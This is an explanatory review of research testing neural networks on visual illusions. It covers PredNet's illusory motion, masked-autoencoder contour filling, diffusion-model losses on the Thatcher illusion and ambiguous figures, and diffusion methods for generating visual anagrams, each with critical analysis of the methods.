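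Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A biological vision inspired framework for machine perception*, report much better results with ICPNet, a network with feedback between its stages. It learned to read ordinary handwritten digits and then had to read digits made of abutting gratings, where guessing gives 10%. Averaged over the four line directions, its accuracy was:

| Spacing in pixels | Accuracy |
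|---|---|
| 4 | 74% |
| 6 | 99% |
| 8 | 46% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 12 | 35% |
| 14 | 88% |

For people, wider spacing generally makes the shapes harder to recognise. The researchers attribute the zigzag to a perceptual bias in the network, but the pixel grid may be a simpler explanation. At spacings of 6, 10 and 14, the two sets of lines are shifted by 3, 5 or 7 pixels, so one set falls on even rows and the other on odd rows. At 4, 8 and 12 the shift is even, so both sets fall on the same kind of row. ICPNet's first block moves its filters two pixels at a time, so it may respond more strongly to one kind of row than to the other. At spacings of 6, 10 and 14, the digit would then stand out from its background in the activations as if it were brighter, and the network would not need an illusory contour to recognise it.

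The separate tests of ICPNet's parts fit this explanation. Adding the first block raised average accuracy from 31% to 90% at spacings of 6, 10 and 14, but lowered it from 23% to 18% at 4, 8 and 12. Fan and Zeng noticed the same split in their DeepAugment networks. At 6, 10 and 14, the line ends with strong responses were all on the same side of the object, and at the other spacings they alternated. One could test this by keeping a spacing of 8 but shifting the lines by 3 pixels instead of 4. If accuracy jumped, the pixel grid would be responsible.

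The results at spacings of 4, 8 and 12 are therefore better evidence about contours. At these spacings, the largest gain came from also training the network to draw the edges of ordinary digits, which raised accuracy from 27% to 52%. Feedback added less, raising the average over all spacings from 21% to 27%. However, the researchers added the parts in a fixed order, so their results don't show how well the finished network would do without feedback.

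### Filling in hidden patches

*Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (October 2026) first tests a masked autoencoder on two pieces of a line with a hidden patch between them. When the pieces lined up, the model usually drew a coherent line across the patch. When the researchers shifted one piece sideways, it often drew a diffuse or displaced mark.

The model's drawing also depended on distant parts of the picture. In a symmetrical pattern of dots, the researchers hid one dot and moved its mirror partner by up to 12 pixels. The dot that the model drew moved with the partner, although nothing near the hidden patch had changed. When they rotated five distant segments of a broken contour, the model drew the hidden segment weaker or more diffuse. These tests used a few pictures, but they rule out a model that only extends the nearest lines.

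In the main experiment, the researchers trained one copy of a pretrained model further on 100,000 photographs and another copy on texforms made from the same photographs. A texform keeps much of a photograph's texture and coarse form but makes its objects unrecognisable. The researchers then hid the gaps in Kanizsa squares with straight, inward-curving or outward-curving sides and compared the edges in the drawings with the expected ones.

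The researchers scored the match between drawn and expected edges with F1, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement. The photograph copy averaged 0.52 and the texform copy 0.26, and the texform copy's edges were less than a third as strong. In the straight-sided example that the researchers illustrate, however, both copies drew the whole expected edge, so the texforms mainly harmed the curved edges.

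Two further shapes set nearby edges against the overall form. One is a cross with an arm hidden. The model can continue the straight edge on either side of the hidden patch, or it can draw the arm that symmetry calls for. The other is a circle with lobes, one of them hidden. The table gives the average squared error against each solution, and a lower number means a closer match:

| Model | Cross, straight edge | Cross, missing arm | Circle, smooth edge | Circle, missing lobe |
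|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.225 | 0.050 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Further training on photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Further training on texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 | 0.022 | 0.122 |

Before further training, the model restored the missing arm. After training on texforms, it continued the straight edge instead, with an error of only 0.007. A model that had merely lost the ability to draw clean edges would match neither solution well, so the texform copy could still draw them but ignored the symmetry. The researchers trained only one copy of each kind, and the spread they report is between test figures, so another training run might give a smaller or larger difference.

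They also looked for the parts of the photograph copy that draw the contours. Its decoder, the half that draws, has 128 attention heads, units that each combine patches in a different way. The researchers ranked the heads by activation patching between aligned and misaligned lines on 24 pictures, then switched off the highest-ranked ones on 40 others. The error in the hidden patch rose from 0.056 to 0.060 with one head off and to 0.081 with 32 off. With all the heads on but the lines misaligned, it was 0.082. Switching off a quarter of the heads therefore cancelled nearly all the benefit of alignment. The researchers did not compare this with switching off randomly chosen heads, and they acknowledge that switching heads off may damage drawing in general.

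None of the 16 heads most important for continuing lines was among the 16 most important for placing the Kanizsa edges correctly. Two random sets of 16 out of 128 heads would share two on average. The model doesn't seem to have a single set of heads for completing contours.

A person looking at a Kanizsa square sees an edge across the gaps even though they can see that the gaps are blank. The masked autoencoder, by contrast, receives no information about the gaps, so an edge is a reasonable guess about something hidden, like the outline of a chair behind a table. Pang and colleagues' network did receive the blank gaps, and its reconstruction differed from them. If that difference isn't blur, it is closer to the human illusion.

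### Reconstructing what a classifier "perceives"

A classifier doesn't output a picture, but researchers can try to recover one from its activations. Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks Trained with Object Recognition*, run a network on an illusory figure, then adjust a second image until its activations match the figure's, while constraining the pixel values in the inducer regions. They report that illusory shapes appeared when they matched the early layers of several convolutional networks, but not with untrained networks or control images.

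This result needs careful interpretation because the original figure has no contour and always matches its own activations perfectly. If the method returns an image with a contour, it has found a different image with nearly the same activations. Many such images may exist because each layer discards some detail, and which one the method finds depends on the starting image and the constraint.

The result could depend heavily on how the constraint works. If the method holds the inducer regions at a plain grey, the stored activations still contain strong responses to the notch edges, and only the free pixels next to the inducers can reproduce them. The corners and the first part of each illusory side are in the same area, so the method might draw them even if there is no illusion in the network. If the method holds the inducers at their original values, leaving the gaps blank matches the stored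 activations perfectly, so the constraint is a less likely source of the contour. The published abstract does not specify which version the study used.

The checks with untrained networks and control images show that the constraint alone isn't enough to produce a contour. It could still produce one when combined with the edge filters that nearly every trained network has in its first layers. Running the same procedure on fixed, unlearned edge filters would test this.

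By contrast, Cheng and colleagues recovered no illusory lines from a classifier's own activations in a check for their brain study. Individual units in the network also did not prefer the same orientation for real and illusory lines. Their image generator had learned to invert activations from photographs and did not hold any pixels fixed. That difference may explain the disagreement, but so may their figures, which were gratings and colour-spreading patterns.

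### Predicting the next frame

The most useful network for studying illusory motion has been PredNet, a video predictor that also follows predictive coding. Each layer predicts its own next input, subtracts the prediction from the actual input, and passes only the error to the layer above. The lowest layer predicts the next frame of the video.

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018), in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, trained PredNet on about 530,000 frames from cameras that visitors to Disney World wore on their caps. To test it on a still picture, they showed it 20 identical copies as video frames. The network predicted frame 21, used that prediction as input to predict frame 22, and then predicted frame 23 in the same way.

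To measure movement, they used optical flow, an algorithm that finds how far each small region of one frame has to move to line up with the next. They first checked the method on videos of a propeller turning at 15 revolutions per minute, or 3 degrees per frame. The propeller rotated in the correct direction in PredNet's predicted frames, although PredNet had not been trained on propellers.

They then showed it Rotating Snakes. After about 400,000 training frames, the predicted frames showed rotation in the direction that people report. In a picture with four rings, some of which people see turning clockwise and others anticlockwise, each ring turned the way people see it turn. The average movement was only 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 for a control picture with the same shapes and colours, in which people see no movement. The difference between the two pictures was far too regular to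 be chance.

PredNet's predictions lacked some features of the human illusion. People don't see a ring turn while they attend to it, whereas all four rings turned in the predictions. Watanabe and colleagues describe PredNet as an abstract reproduction of a small part of biological vision, but they still take the result as support for predictive coding as an explanation of motion illusions.

### Ten more copies

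Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, repeated the test with a network that Watanabe's group had trained and shared. They trained ten new copies on the same videos, each starting from different random weights. They added new figures, including a coloured version of the Fraser-Wilcox illusion, an older figure in which smooth gradients seem to drift.

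| Figure | People | Shared network | Ten new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating Snakes, colour | anticlockwise | anticlockwise | 4 anticlockwise, 1 clockwise, 5 weak or no rotation |
| Rotating Snakes, greyscale | rotation | no rotation | no rotation |
| Symmetrical control | no rotation | no rotation | no rotation |
| Fraser-Wilcox, colour | clockwise | clockwise | 4 clockwise, 4 anticlockwise |

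With the main figure, four of the five copies that showed clear rotation turned in the direction people see. If the direction were random, at least four of five would match people about 19% of the time. With the Fraser-Wilcox figure, the copies split evenly between the two directions. All the copies had the same design and training videos, so neither predictive coding nor the videos are enough to determine the direction.

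The greyscale result is more damaging, because people still see the snakes rotate without colour, but none of the copies predicted rotation for the greyscale figure. Neither did ten more networks that Kirubeswaran and Storrs trained on greyscale video, so unfamiliarity with grey pictures can't explain the failure.

They also tested single pairs of neighbouring bars from the snakes, such as a black bar beside a blue one. Earlier experiments had found that people see a slight drift in every pair, in the same direction as in the whole figure. The shared network predicted movement in that direction for three of the four coloured pairs and two of the four grey ones, and never predicted movement in the opposite direction. The new copies disagreed with one another on every pair, and a copy's results on the pairs did not predict its result on the full figure.

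One theory of the illusion holds that high-contrast parts of the pattern reach the brain's motion detectors sooner, which the brain interprets as movement. Such delays do occur in cells of the monkey visual cortex. Kirubeswaran and Storrs tested for them in PredNet's lowest layer by suddenly presenting a single bar, but the activations changed immediately whatever the bar's colour. Even where the shared network agreed with people, a simple delay of this kind was evidently not the cause.

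People also differ in what they see. In the original study of the Fraser-Wilcox figure, 41% of participants saw no movement, movement in the opposite direction, or a direction that kept changing. Disagreement among networks therefore doesn't by itself make them unlike people. But a single network that matches most people is weak evidence for a theory if retrained copies of it often don't, and Watanabe and colleagues' original claim was based on one set of trained weights at a time.

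### Could illusory motion be a best guess?

Predictive coding is not the only explanation that makes illusions a product of what a system has learned. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002), in *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts*, start from the fact that the eye's measurements of movement are noisy. They assume that the visual system combines these measurements with a prior expectation that slow movement is more common than fast movement. For a simple pattern that moves in one direction, the resulting estimate is

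estimated speed = true speed × C / (C + k)

where C grows with the square of the contrast and k is larger when the measurements are noisier or the preference for slow movement is stronger. If C is 4 times k, the estimate is 80% of the true speed. Halving the contrast divides C by 4, and the estimate falls to 50%. This matches the human tendency to see low-contrast patterns as slower than they are. The same model also predicts several errors that people make about the direction in which a shape is moving. These are errors, but a system with noisy measurements could not do better on average.

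This account also has difficulty explaining Rotating Snakes. The picture is still, so the true speed is zero, and the formula gives an estimate of zero at every contrast. Small eye movements could change this by moving the picture across the retina, but in this simple version the errors for leftward and rightward movements are equal and opposite, so they would cancel over time. The account needs something else to make the two directions unequal, such as the response delays that Kirubeswaran and Storrs looked for.

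PredNet's predictions don't fit the idea of a best guess well either. The network received 20 identical frames, which is strong evidence that nothing was moving. It may have learned to expect movement because its training videos came from a camera on a walking person's cap, which is almost never still. That would explain some drift, but not drift in a particular direction. And if rotation were the best guess based on those videos, copies of the network trained on them should tend to predict it.

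The masked autoencoder's drawings are a better match. The model cannot see the hidden patch, so it has to rely on what it learned from its training pictures, and its drawings changed when the researchers changed those pictures. None of these studies changed PredNet's training videos in a comparable way. Training several copies on footage from a fixed camera and several on footage that always pans left would show whether the illusory rotation depends on the movement in the videos or on the random initial weights.

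## How does a generative model judge ambiguous figures and distorted faces?

Researchers use a diffusion model's prediction loss to test pictures such as the duck-rabbit, which has no gap to fill, or a portrait with upside-down eyes, where every pixel is visible. Measuring what a model adds to a picture, as they can with a masked autoencoder or PredNet, doesn't work for these. A diffusion model should predict a picture more accurately if it resembles the training pictures, so a higher loss can be a sign that something in the picture is unusual.

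### Choosing between captions

A text-to-image model also receives a caption, and its prediction changes with the words. Researchers can therefore use it as a classifier without further training. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, did this as follows:

1. A program mixes random noise into the picture at a random noise level.
2. The model predicts the clean picture from the noisy one, once for each candidate caption, such as "A bad photo of a dog" or "A bad photo of a clock".
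3. The program measures the squared difference between each prediction and the original picture.
4. It repeats this with fresh noise at other noise levels, averages the errors for each caption, and chooses the caption with the smallest average.

As a formula:

chosen caption = the c with the smallest average of w_t × ‖x − x̂(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here x is the original picture, x_t its noisy version, x̂ the model's prediction under caption c, and ‖…‖² the sum of squared differences over all pixels. The weight w_t was exp(−7t), where t runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (only noise), so low noise levels count most.

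If all captions are equally likely beforehand, the most probable caption is the one under which the picture is most probable. The weighted error is only a rough stand-in for that probability because the weights are a rule of thumb.

Suppose the duck-rabbit gives these errors (all invented):

| Noise level t | Weight | Error, "duck" | Error, "rabbit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
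| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.110 | 0.130 |

The weighted errors add up to 0.0153 for "duck" and 0.0149 for "rabbit", so the classifier returns "rabbit". Without the weights, the average errors are 0.057 and 0.063, and it returns "duck". The answer can therefore depend on how the researchers weight the noise levels. A single answer also hides how close the two errors are, which is the interesting result for an ambiguous figure.

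### Shape, texture and human errors

Jaini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti in this way. Imagen is a diffusion model that works on pixels, while Parti builds a picture piece by piece and computes its probability in a single pass. The researchers compared the models with 90 people and dozens of discriminative networks on 17 sets of distorted or unusual pictures.

One set of images combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a dog filled with the texture of a clock. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, among those that match either the shape or the texture. If a model names the shape in 600 pictures, the texture in 200 and something else in 400, its shape bias is 600/800, or 75%. People averaged 96%. Imagen reached 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%, while a standard ResNet-50 reached 21%.

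The measure leaves out the 400 wrong answers in this example, so a model can score highly while recognising little. The score also depends on the captions. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with their captions, had a shape bias of 80% with one caption per category but 57% with 80. The generators used one caption per category, so 80% is the fairer comparison.

Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same pictures:

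κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two observers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68% of pictures. If they instead agree in this way on 80% of pictures, κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest of any model at the time. Stable Diffusion reached 0.26 and Parti 0.23, while CLIP, a discriminative network, reached 0.28 with 80 captions. Of the three generators, only Imagen made more human-like errors than the best discriminative networks.

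### Generative training or blur?

Jaini and colleagues suspected that learning to remove noise makes a model rely on coarse detail, which survives more noise than fine texture does. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on photographs with noise of the kind that diffusion models learn to remove:

| ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
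| Trained with noise, tested without | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Trained and tested with noise | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |

The network never learned to generate anything, yet its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when the test pictures were also noisy. The noise-trained network also trained for more than three times as long, which may have contributed. In the last row, shape bias is highest but the errors are the least human-like, so the two measures can move in opposite directions.

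A simpler explanation for Imagen's results appeared in 2026. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk every picture to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, which removes fine detail before the model does anything. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, removed the same detail from the input of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, without retraining it:

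| | Shape bias | Error consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, pictures blurred | 96% | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The shrunken pictures are the fairest comparison, because Wolff and colleagues tuned the strength of the blur on this same benchmark. With shrunken pictures, OpenCLIP's errors still became more human-like than Imagen's. This is probably because the people in these experiments saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for human vision to pick up much fine detail. The best blur roughly matched that limit.

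Shrinking can't explain Stable Diffusion's shape bias of 93%, because that model received pictures 512 pixels wide. The noise in the classification procedure may blur the pictures instead, but Wolff and colleagues' result for Imagen doesn't show that this happens in Stable Diffusion.

The networks in these comparisons differ in size, design and training pictures. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) varied only the training goal. It trained the same design 11 times, changing a setting α that runs from 0, where the network learns only to label pictures, to 1, where it learns only how probable pictures are. Shape bias rose with α, to nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. On six comparisons with people, including judgments of gloss and of how similar two distorted patches look, the best match always came from a mixture with α between 0.3 and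 0.8.

This result is partly built in on the tasks that require naming objects, because a network with α = 1 has never learned which output belongs to which label. The gloss result is more informative. The pure labelling network matched people better than the pure generative one, and a mixture matched them better than either. This comparison is better controlled than any possible with the church model and ResNet-50, but none of the six tasks used a classical illusion.

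### The duck-rabbit under two captions

Jaini and colleagues also claimed that generators "understand certain visual illusions". They used four pictures: the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people see as either a young or an old woman, a rock that resembles a face, and a portrait by the painter Giuseppe Arcimboldo made of vegetables. They asked each model to reconstruct a picture under different captions, such as "an image of a duck" and "an image of a rabbit". They replaced Parti with Muse, another generator, because Parti can't edit pictures.

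A reconstruction counted as a success if it showed the animal named in the caption and placed it where people see it. The models turned the duck-rabbit into a duck facing left or a rabbit facing right, and they put a face in the correct position on the rock.

This evidence consists of a few qualitative examples, without a score or a comparison with unambiguous pictures. A reconstruction also mixes information from the picture and the caption. At high noise the model draws mostly what the caption describes, and at intermediate levels it might turn any dark shape with two projections into a rabbit.

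A caption can distort a model's reconstruction of a picture even when the picture is unambiguous. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 2 a picture of a table and a round clock. With the caption "a square table and another object", the reconstructed clock took on square forms while the table barely changed. Without the word "square", the clock stayed round.

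The position and direction of the animals are better evidence than their mere presence, because the same two projections have to become a bill in one case and ears in the other. But a model that can fit an animal to any outline would manage this too. Two controls would help:

- **Other captions for the same figure.** If "an image of a cat" produces an equally convincing cat in the same outline, the duck and the rabbit show little about ambiguity.
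- **The same captions for other figures.** These could be an ordinary duck, an ordinary rabbit, and a duck-rabbit with its projections removed. If the model turns the ordinary duck into an equally good rabbit, the caption is doing the work.

Researchers could use the prediction loss instead of judging by eye. For each figure, they could measure how much each caption lowers the loss compared with an empty caption. If a model treats the duck-rabbit as ambiguous, "duck" and "rabbit" should lower the loss by similar amounts, and "cat" should not lower it. For an ordinary duck, only "duck" should lower the loss.

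Even this would not show that the model's answer depends on the right part of the figure. Fathi and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2 on pictures of two fruits in their natural colours, such as a red strawberry beside a yellow banana, and scored captions like "a yellow strawberry and another object". The caption with the other fruit's colour had the lowest loss in 64% of cases, and the correct caption did in only 21%. OpenCLIP did worse, at 87% and 11%, so the problem is not specific to diffusion models. A caption can evidently score best because its words match something elsewhere in the picture.

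Fathi and colleagues also mapped the error at each pixel, and such maps could show this. For the duck-rabbit, the errors under the "duck" and "rabbit" captions should differ mainly around the projections and the face.

All four of Jaini and colleagues' pictures are available on Wikimedia Commons, so the models may have trained on copies whose captions mention both readings. New ambiguous pictures, which diffusion models can now produce, would avoid that problem. The procedure also runs each caption separately, so it can test whether both readings fit a figure, but not whether one reading excludes the other, as it does for people.

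### The Thatcher illusion without captions

The Thatcher illusion allows a more exact test because people can rate how odd a face looks. In *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, Taiki Fukiage (October 2026) measured the prediction loss of 16 open image generators and 9 open video generators, using an empty or neutral caption. The video models received each picture as a short clip of identical frames.

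The faces were 140 public-domain portraits. A program flipped the eyes and mouth of each one vertically, in place, and blended the edges into the surrounding skin. Each original and its altered version appeared both upright and inverted, which gave 280 pairs. People rated single pictures from 1 (very unnatural) to 5 (natural). Fukiage excluded those whose ratings disagreed strongly with everyone else's, which left 143 people. Each picture had about 36 ratings.

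For each pair, Fukiage computed two differences:

human effect = rating of the original − rating of the altered picture

model effect = loss of the altered picture − loss of the original

Both are positive if the alteration makes the picture worse. To put them on a common scale, Fukiage divided each by its standard deviation across all 280 pairs:

| | Upright faces | Inverted faces |
|---|---|---|
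| People | 2.73 | 1.09 |
| All 25 generators, median | 2.24 | 0.84 |
| Five generators closest to people, median | 2.44 | 0.91 |

Turning the whole face upside down reduced the effect by 60% for people and by about 62% for the median generator. The models showed this pattern, known as the Thatcher illusion, without training on human ratings.

The median score was positive, so something other than a preference for upright eyes and mouths must raise the loss for altered inverted faces. Flipping the eyes and mouth in an inverted face makes them upright again, apart from swapping left and right. A model that only preferred upright features, whatever face surrounded them, would therefore have a lower loss for the altered faces, and the score would be negative.

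One possible cause is the mismatch between the flipped features and the rest of the face. Another is the blended edge around each flipped feature, which is present in both orientations. Fukiage tested standard measures of image quality, which should react to visible editing, and found almost no correlation with the human ratings. This makes the edges a less likely cause. To isolate the mismatch, one could make the same flips on eyes and mouths placed on a blank oval, where there is no face for them to mismatch.

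A preference for upright features may still explain the difference between the two orientations. If this preference raises the loss for upright faces and lowers it for inverted ones, while the mismatch raises both equally, the median scores in the table split into 1.54 for the mismatch and 0.70 for the preference. For people, the values are 1.91 and 0.82. These scores alone therefore don't prove that the models process an upright face as a whole, as many psychologists think people do.

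Lack of experience with upside-down pictures could also reduce the effect. Jaini and colleagues found that their three generators were much worse than people at naming rotated pictures. A model that has learned little about how inverted faces look would penalise a misplaced mouth only weakly. But lack of experience could also contribute to the effect in people, so it could be a shared cause and not necessarily a flaw in the test.

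### How closely do the models follow individual ratings?

Across the 280 pairs, the correlation between the human and model effects had a median of 0.747 and reached 0.841 in the best generator. Much of this correlation comes from the difference between upright and inverted faces, which is large for both people and models. After Fukiage subtracted the average for each orientation, the median correlation fell to 0.411. Within each orientation, then, the models still track which faces people find more distorted, but much less closely.

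The instructions told participants that the eyes and mouth might have been edited, so their ratings may partly measure how easily they spotted the editing rather than how strange the face looked.

Image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, also show a Thatcher effect, so generative training is not necessary for it. Fukiage tested 12 encoders by measuring how far apart the numbers for the two versions of each face were, and found that they were less sensitive to the alteration when the faces were inverted. Fukiage cites 2021 work by Jacob and colleagues that found the same dependence on orientation in feedforward networks.

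The generators matched the ratings more closely. The five best had a median correlation of 0.816, compared with 0.660 for the five best encoders, even though Fukiage had chosen each encoder's layer to fit the ratings as well as possible. A generator's loss still correlated with the ratings at 0.676 after what the encoder scores could predict was statistically removed. When what the generator's loss could predict was removed instead, the encoder scores correlated at only 0.130.

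The comparison is limited because a distance between two pictures can only show that they differ, while a difference in loss can also show which one is less typical. Encoders might do better with a measure that also shows this.

The generators also differ widely in their training. Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached a correlation of 0.825, and the largest of three generators trained only on ImageNet reached 0.577. A model can therefore show some of the effect without training on a special set of portraits.

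### Why the loss of a single picture isn't enough

A high loss for a single picture did not mean that it looked unnatural. The median correlation between loss and rated unnaturalness was 0.236 for original faces and −0.090 for altered faces. For the rendered scenes in Fukiage's second experiment, the corresponding values were −0.145 and −0.203.

Most of the loss comes from detail that is hard to predict. Suppose a face with curly hair has a loss of 0.080 and one with smooth hair has 0.050, and flipping the eyes and mouth adds 0.002 to each. The normal curly-haired face has a much higher loss than the distorted smooth-haired one. Subtracting each original's loss from that of its distorted version removes the effect of the hair and leaves 0.002 for both. Fukiage also used the same random noise for both images in a pair, so differences in the noise don't obscure this small change.

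Pairing images is not enough if the alteration changes the amount of detail. When Fukiage deleted a shadow from a scene, the loss fell in every model, although a missing shadow is physically wrong. Blurring a photograph also tended to lower the loss even as the picture looked worse to people, while adding noise raised it. The main experiments therefore only rearranged what was already in the picture.

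The caption method also relies on differences, but it changes only the words, whereas Fukiage's method changes the picture and keeps the words fixed. Because the picture stays the same, the hard-to-predict detail is the same for every caption.

### Shadows and reflections

The second experiment used 288 pairs of pictures, for which a program rendered scenes of simple objects and then made the lighting inconsistent. In a third of the pairs it swapped the shadows of two objects, in another third it swapped their reflections, and in the rest it mirrored one object so that its shading no longer matched that of its neighbours. People often overlook such errors, so a model that resembled people would overlook the same ones.

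The correlation with people's ratings was lower here, with a median of 0.334 and a maximum of 0.639. But like people, the models were sensitive to the swap when the two shadows came from teapots facing different ways, and barely responded to it when they came from knotted rings, whose shadows have no obvious direction. The encoders responded strongly even to the swap with knotted rings.

They parted most clearly on the colour of reflections. In some pairs, an object and its reflection differed slightly in hue, by a twentieth of the colour circle, and in others they had opposite hues. For cubes, the standardised scores were:

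| | Slight difference | Opposite hue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.73 | 2.25 |
| Generators | 0.48 | 2.48 |

People treated nearly any mismatch as wrong, while the models' loss grew with the size of the mismatch. Part of this difference may come from the instructions, which asked people whether the reflection matched the object, so anyone who noticed a difference in colour would honestly answer no. A prediction loss has no such rule, and a slight change in hue barely changes the pixel values.

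The results for mirrored objects are less certain because Fukiage's screening removed 36 of the 52 people in that group. Those 36 rated the altered pictures only 0.05 points lower than the originals, compared with 1.0 points for the 16 who remained. Some may not have been paying attention, but an attentive person who can't see the lighting error would give similar ratings, so the screening may have excluded some of the people whose tolerance the experiment aimed to measure. Including everyone lowered the median correlation with the models only from 0.277 to 0.255, so the ranking of the pictures is fairly reliable, but the average size of the human effect is not.

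### Which noise level matches people best?

All these results average the loss over many noise levels. Fukiage also examined each level separately to find where the model is most sensitive to the alteration and where it agrees best with people. Sensitivity is how much the alteration raises the loss, relative to the spread of that increase across pairs. Agreement is how well the differences in loss match the ratings.

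The models usually agreed most with people at a noisier level than the one at which they were most sensitive to errors. This was true of 20 of the 25 models for faces and all 25 for lighting. On a scale from 0 (most noise) to 1 (least), the median gap between the two levels was 0.14 for faces and 0.44 for lighting.

This finding matters for anyone who tests an illusion at a single noise level. Ranka and Chopra mainly tested low noise levels, where a network may respond strongly to a difference between two regions without responding as people do. The finding may not carry over to their measurements, which were of activations rather than losses, but it is a reason to repeat them at intermediate noise.

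Fukiage suggests that a model sets the overall layout of a picture at intermediate noise levels and adds fine detail later. Whether a mouth fits its face depends on layout, while the exact texture of a lip is a detail that can raise the loss without bothering people. The gap was 0.58 for reflection errors but only 0.05 for shadow errors, where just 15 of the 25 models had the later peak in sensitivity.

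Larger models aren't necessarily more human-like. Larger generators were more sensitive to errors in reflections, but their judgments agreed no better with people's.

Picking the best noise level for each model would raise the reported correlations, but it would use the same human ratings to choose the level and to measure the correlation. To get a fair estimate, one could choose the level using half of the faces and measure the correlation on the other half.

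## Can image generators make new illusions, and what does that show about them?

If part of what a model computes matches how pictures look to people, researchers should be able to use the model to design pictures that mislead people. This reverses the earlier tests, since the model makes the picture and people judge it.

In 2018, Robert Max Williams and Roman Yampolskiy collected a dataset of illusion pictures and tried to get a network to generate new ones, but this early attempt failed. MIT Technology Review reported the result in *Neural networks don't understand what optical illusions are* (2018). Gomez-Villa and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of a defined target. A network trained on pictures of illusions can learn what they have in common, such as stripes and strong contrast, but its training doesn't measure whether a person would misjudge any part of the images it generates.

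In later methods, researchers decide in advance what people should see. Some write a caption for each way of viewing the picture, and others choose a patch and the colour it should appear to have.

### One picture under two captions

A visual anagram shows one thing upright and another when someone turns it or rearranges its pieces. Geng, Park and Owens (2023), in *Visual Anagrams*, make such pictures with an existing text-to-image diffusion model and no further training. Suppose the picture should show a rabbit upright and an elephant upside down. The program starts from random noise and repeats these steps:

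1. It makes a copy of the noisy picture and turns the copy upside down.
2. The network predicts the noise in the upright picture under the caption "a painting of a rabbit", and the noise in the turned copy under "a painting of an elephant".
3. The program turns the second prediction back, so that both predictions refer to the same pixels.
4. It averages the two predictions and uses the average to remove some of the noise.

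For N views, the formula is

combined noise = (1/N) × sum over i of v_i⁻¹( predicted noise for v_i(x_t) under caption c_i )

where v_i is the transformation that produces view i and v_i⁻¹ undoes it. For the upright view, v_i leaves the picture as it is.

Not every transformation works. A transformed picture still has to contain picture and noise in the proportions the network learned from, and the noise values still have to be independent, with a variance of 1. If each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones, the transformation is a matrix A that acts on picture and noise separately:

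A x_t = √a_t · A x_0 + √(1 − a_t) · A noise

The proportions stay the same, but the noise may change. The variances and covariances of the transformed noise are the entries of A Aᵀ, so the noise keeps its original distribution only if A Aᵀ is the identity matrix, meaning A is orthogonal.

Turning a picture upside down meets this condition because it only moves pixels around, and independent random numbers stay independent when shuffled. The same is true of cutting the picture into jigsaw pieces that fit together in two ways. Swapping light and dark also works because, with pixel values on a scale from −1 to +1, it only reverses the sign of the noise.

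Geng and colleagues tried to recreate "The Dress", a photograph in which some people see a blue and black dress and others a white and gold one. They changed the white balance by multiplying the pixel values by a constant, but this failed and the results had spots. A factor of 1.2 would raise the variance of the noise from 1 to 1.44, and the network may treat the excess as part of the picture. A rotation by 45 degrees also failed when the program computed each new pixel as a weighted average of four old ones. With equal weights, this cuts the variance to a quarter, and neighbouring pixels become correlated because they share some of the same sources.

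Rotation also causes a problem for models that work on compressed images. Each position in Stable Diffusion's grid stores a small block of the image, so rotating the grid moves the blocks without rotating their contents. This made straight lines come out thatched, so Geng and colleagues used DeepFloyd, which works on pixels.

### Overlays and viewing distance

*Diffusion Illusions* (Burgert, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a slower method that reverses the caption test for the duck-rabbit by keeping the caption fixed and changing the picture. The program adds noise to the picture, the network predicts that noise given the caption, and the program adjusts the picture based on the difference between the predicted and actual noise. In a second phase, the model redraws each view to fit its caption better, and the program moves the view towards the redrawn version.

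The method can also combine several pictures. In one design, four printed transparencies each show a different subject, and a fifth appears when someone stacks them in front of a light. In another, turning one transparency on top of a second reveals a different subject in each of four positions. Burgert and colleagues printed and photographed both kinds.

Hybrid images combine the coarse shapes of one picture with the fine detail of another. People see the second picture up close and the first from far away, where they can't make out the detail. Blurring doesn't work as a view in the anagram method because it discards detail that no later step can restore. A later method by Geng, Park and Owens instead combines the coarse part of the noise prediction for one caption with the fine part of the prediction for another.

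### How well do the pictures work?

Most of the scoring relies on CLIP, which measures how similar a picture is to a caption. Geng and colleagues' alignment score is the lower of the similarities between each view and its own caption, so a picture can't score well by showing only one of its two subjects. For 45 pairs of subjects, with ten upside-down illusions per pair, their method's 95th-percentile score was 0.327, compared with 0.316 for an earlier program by Matthew Tancik and 0.260 for Burgert and colleagues' method. Tancik's program alternates between the two captions from step to step instead of averaging.

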